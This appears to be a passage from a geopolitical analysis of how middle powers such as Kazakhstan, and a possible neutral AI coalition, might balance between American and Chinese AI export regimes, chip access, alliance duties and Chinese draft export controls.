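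These figures overstate how much the uranium protects Kazakhstan. American power companies could eventually buy uranium elsewhere, but Kazakhstan could not quickly replace a data centre full of Nvidia chips. The more of the $10 billion Kazakhstan spends, the more it would lose if Washington cut off new chips, so its bargaining position could weaken as its AI industry grows.

A rough calculation with invented numbers helps explain why Kazakhstan might stay in both groups anyway. Suppose membership of the American group is worth 10 to Kazakhstan and membership of WAICO is worth 2. Staying in both brings 12 if Washington tolerates it and 2 if Washington expels Kazakhstan, while leaving WAICO guarantees 10. Kazakhstan should then stay in both only if it thinks the chance of expulsion is below 20%. But if leaving WAICO would annoy Beijing enough that Kazakhstan lost 5 in trade and investment,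 the threshold rises to 70%. China's likely reaction matters much more here than the value of WAICO's own services.

Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" but that Kazakhstan was in a "very precarious spot". The political scientist Zamir Karazhanov told Haidar that Kazakhstan was unlikely to give up working with China on AI, and that much would depend on how far Washington was prepared to go. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the rivalry gives "swing countries" like Kazakhstan some power, especially over Beijing, which has fewer allies and needs to win these countries over.

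Kazakhstan's policy is neutral in the sense that it deals with both sides. This makes the country safer, or at least richer, but it offers nothing to a superpower that falls behind. A coalition that wanted to slow the main race would also have to offer something to whichever superpower fell behind, and Washington objects even to countries dealing with both sides.

### China's own restrictions

A country that fears American conditions might plan to rely on open Chinese models, since nobody can recall a file it has already downloaded. But in the summer, Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

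The draft has large gaps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and new open-source exports would get simpler licences. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. But exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

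The controls would apply mainly to deploying restricted models abroad. A foreign ministry could use such a model over the internet, where the Chinese company could cut off its access, but the company would need permission to install the model in the ministry's own data centre.

China is still more open with its models than America was in June, when the US government barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. But a coalition could no longer assume that the next good Chinese model would be free to download. It might have to collect models while they were available and learn to improve them itself. That would require many of the chips and engineers it had hoped to do without.

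### Whether the leaders see a military or an economic race

A year before these events, Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argued that how much room countries have to stay neutral depends on what Washington and Beijing think they are racing for. He described three possibilities.

If the United States and China both see AI mainly as a weapon, they will keep their best systems for a small circle of trusted partners. Other countries then have to pick a patron, as members of NATO did when they relied on American nuclear weapons for protection. To join, they must supply something essential and show that they can guard model weights and stop chips from being smuggled to the other side. Countries that cannot do both have to make do with older tools.

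If the leaders see AI as more like oil, they will want to sell as much of it as possible. A middle power then needs only a good source of income and can trade with both sides, as India has often tried to do. Leicht thinks this might be the most stable of the three and would spread AI fairly evenly.

The hardest case for middle powers is one in which the United States restricts its best models because it expects them to matter in war, while China, which is behind, gives its models away to win customers and allies. A country must then choose between expensive access to the best AI and cheap access to something slightly worse. If it picks the cheap option, it may regret it if the restricted abilities turn out to be vital for its security.

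By July 2026 the race looked much like the mixed case. Anthropic and the US government restricted the models best at finding security holes, while Xi offered open models. But Leicht had also written that China was too far behind to realistically restrict exports "just yet", and that even China might have to release fewer models if they became too easy to misuse. The October draft suggests this has begun. If both leaders now treat their best models as weapons, countries in the middle will have less room to stay neutral than they had in July.

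American policy fits more than one category, because Washington also wants American companies to sell chips and data centres in countries such as Kazakhstan. It seems to be making loyalty a condition of these sales. Leicht also describes this approach, in which a leader attaches conditions to its exports in order to build alliances and shut its rival out of markets.

His argument implies that a coalition can most easily stay neutral when its protection matters least. In an economic race, neutrality is easy, but falling behind mostly means being poorer, so protection from it would do little to reduce the pressure to race. Protection would matter much more in a military race, but the leaders would then be least willing to let anyone stay neutral. A coalition might therefore do best to form early, while the leaders still care about sales, and get its chips and models before they change their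 minds.

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers are independent enough to stay neutral. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November, he warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, having their own model would not be enough, because a superpower could still put pressure on them through trade or defence. The superpowers also depend on smaller nations for some things, such as Kazakhstan's uranium and Dutch chipmaking machines, but these countries have struggled to turn that into much political influence, at least when acting alone.

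Chatham House is pessimistic for different reasons. It argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to secret model weights. Middle powers, in its view, worry so much about getting access to AI that they have lost interest in strict rules. It thinks serious cooperation may come only after a crisis, when inaction hurts governments more than cooperation does. A coalition that already had engineers and agreed procedures would be more useful at that point than one that still had to negotiate its founding treaty.

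### How a coalition could lose its neutrality

A coalition that begins with good intentions and a balanced membership could still drift towards one side. The pressure would probably start with chips and cloud computing. The Blueprint for a bridge-power partnership relies on American chips, and other countries that supply essential parts of the industry, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, belong to Pax Silica. A coalition that lost access to chips and cloud computing would fall behind quickly. If it had a quarter of the leader's computing power and could buy no more, while the leader doubled its own each year, it would have a sixteenth after two years.

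The coalition could buy from both the United States and China. If each had an independent 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year, the chance of losing both would be only 1%. But the chance of losing at least one would be 19%, so the plan works only if the coalition can manage with half its supplies. The risks are also unlikely to be independent, because buying Chinese chips could lead Washington to cut the coalition off. The draft letter contained a similar threat against countries that joined WAICO.

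**Access conditions** are a less open form of pressure, because a supplier can reward a friendly country without threatening anyone else. The United States relaxed its limits on AI chips for the UAE after the country supported it in the Iran conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Other governments could conclude that supporting the United States in a war would improve their access to chips. A coalition could protect itself by insisting on long contracts with no political conditions and taking possession of model weights at the start. But American or Chinese law could still override a contract, and the weights would slowly go out of date. Suppliers would also have little reason to agree to these terms unless the coalition had something they badly needed.

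Many members would have alliance duties that long predate the coalition. Japan, South Korea and Australia have defence treaties with the United States, so Washington would expect their help in a war with China. Pax Silica already mixes economics with security partnerships. According to Jewish Insider, the United States, Israel and the UAE held their first three-way economic talks at the Pax Silica summit in June, and Israel sent a reserve brigadier general who heads its national AI body.

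To reassure China, the coalition might forbid members to use the shared system in any war that did not begin with an attack on a member. It could also recruit countries with different partners, such as India and Indonesia, and require some of them to approve any change to the rule. But an American ally could keep to this rule and still offer Washington its bases or its own AI, so the rule might not fully reassure China. If the United States demanded the shared system too, most allies would probably break their promise to the coalition, because they rely on the United States for their defence.

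**Intelligence ties** are harder to see. Britain heard about the encryption weaknesses before most of the world because the United States told it. If Britain, Canada and Australia joined a coalition, their officials might know about a dangerous flaw and be unable to tell the other members. They might also pass the coalition's findings to the United States. The coalition could require that everyone, including both superpowers, be told about serious flaws at the same time. That rule would deal with flaws the coalition discovered itself, but not with secrets its members received from others, since a country that broke its promise to the Americans would soon stop hearing from them. China also could not check whether someone in London or Canberra had passed on a warning a week early.

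The last danger is **military use by members**. A model that can repair software can also be used to attack it, so a ban on offensive use would need a way to detect violations. The coalition could give each country its own copy of the patches and scanning tools, and keep its strongest general model on shared servers that record every request. Members would then keep some protection if they lost access to the servers, and the records would make it harder to plan an attack in secret.

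But a rival would believe those records only if it could read them. If Chinese inspectors saw every request from Japan, they would learn which Japanese power stations had weaknesses and how long repairs were taking. The coalition could ask inspectors from countries outside both blocs to read the records instead, but Beijing and Washington would first have to agree on which countries those were.
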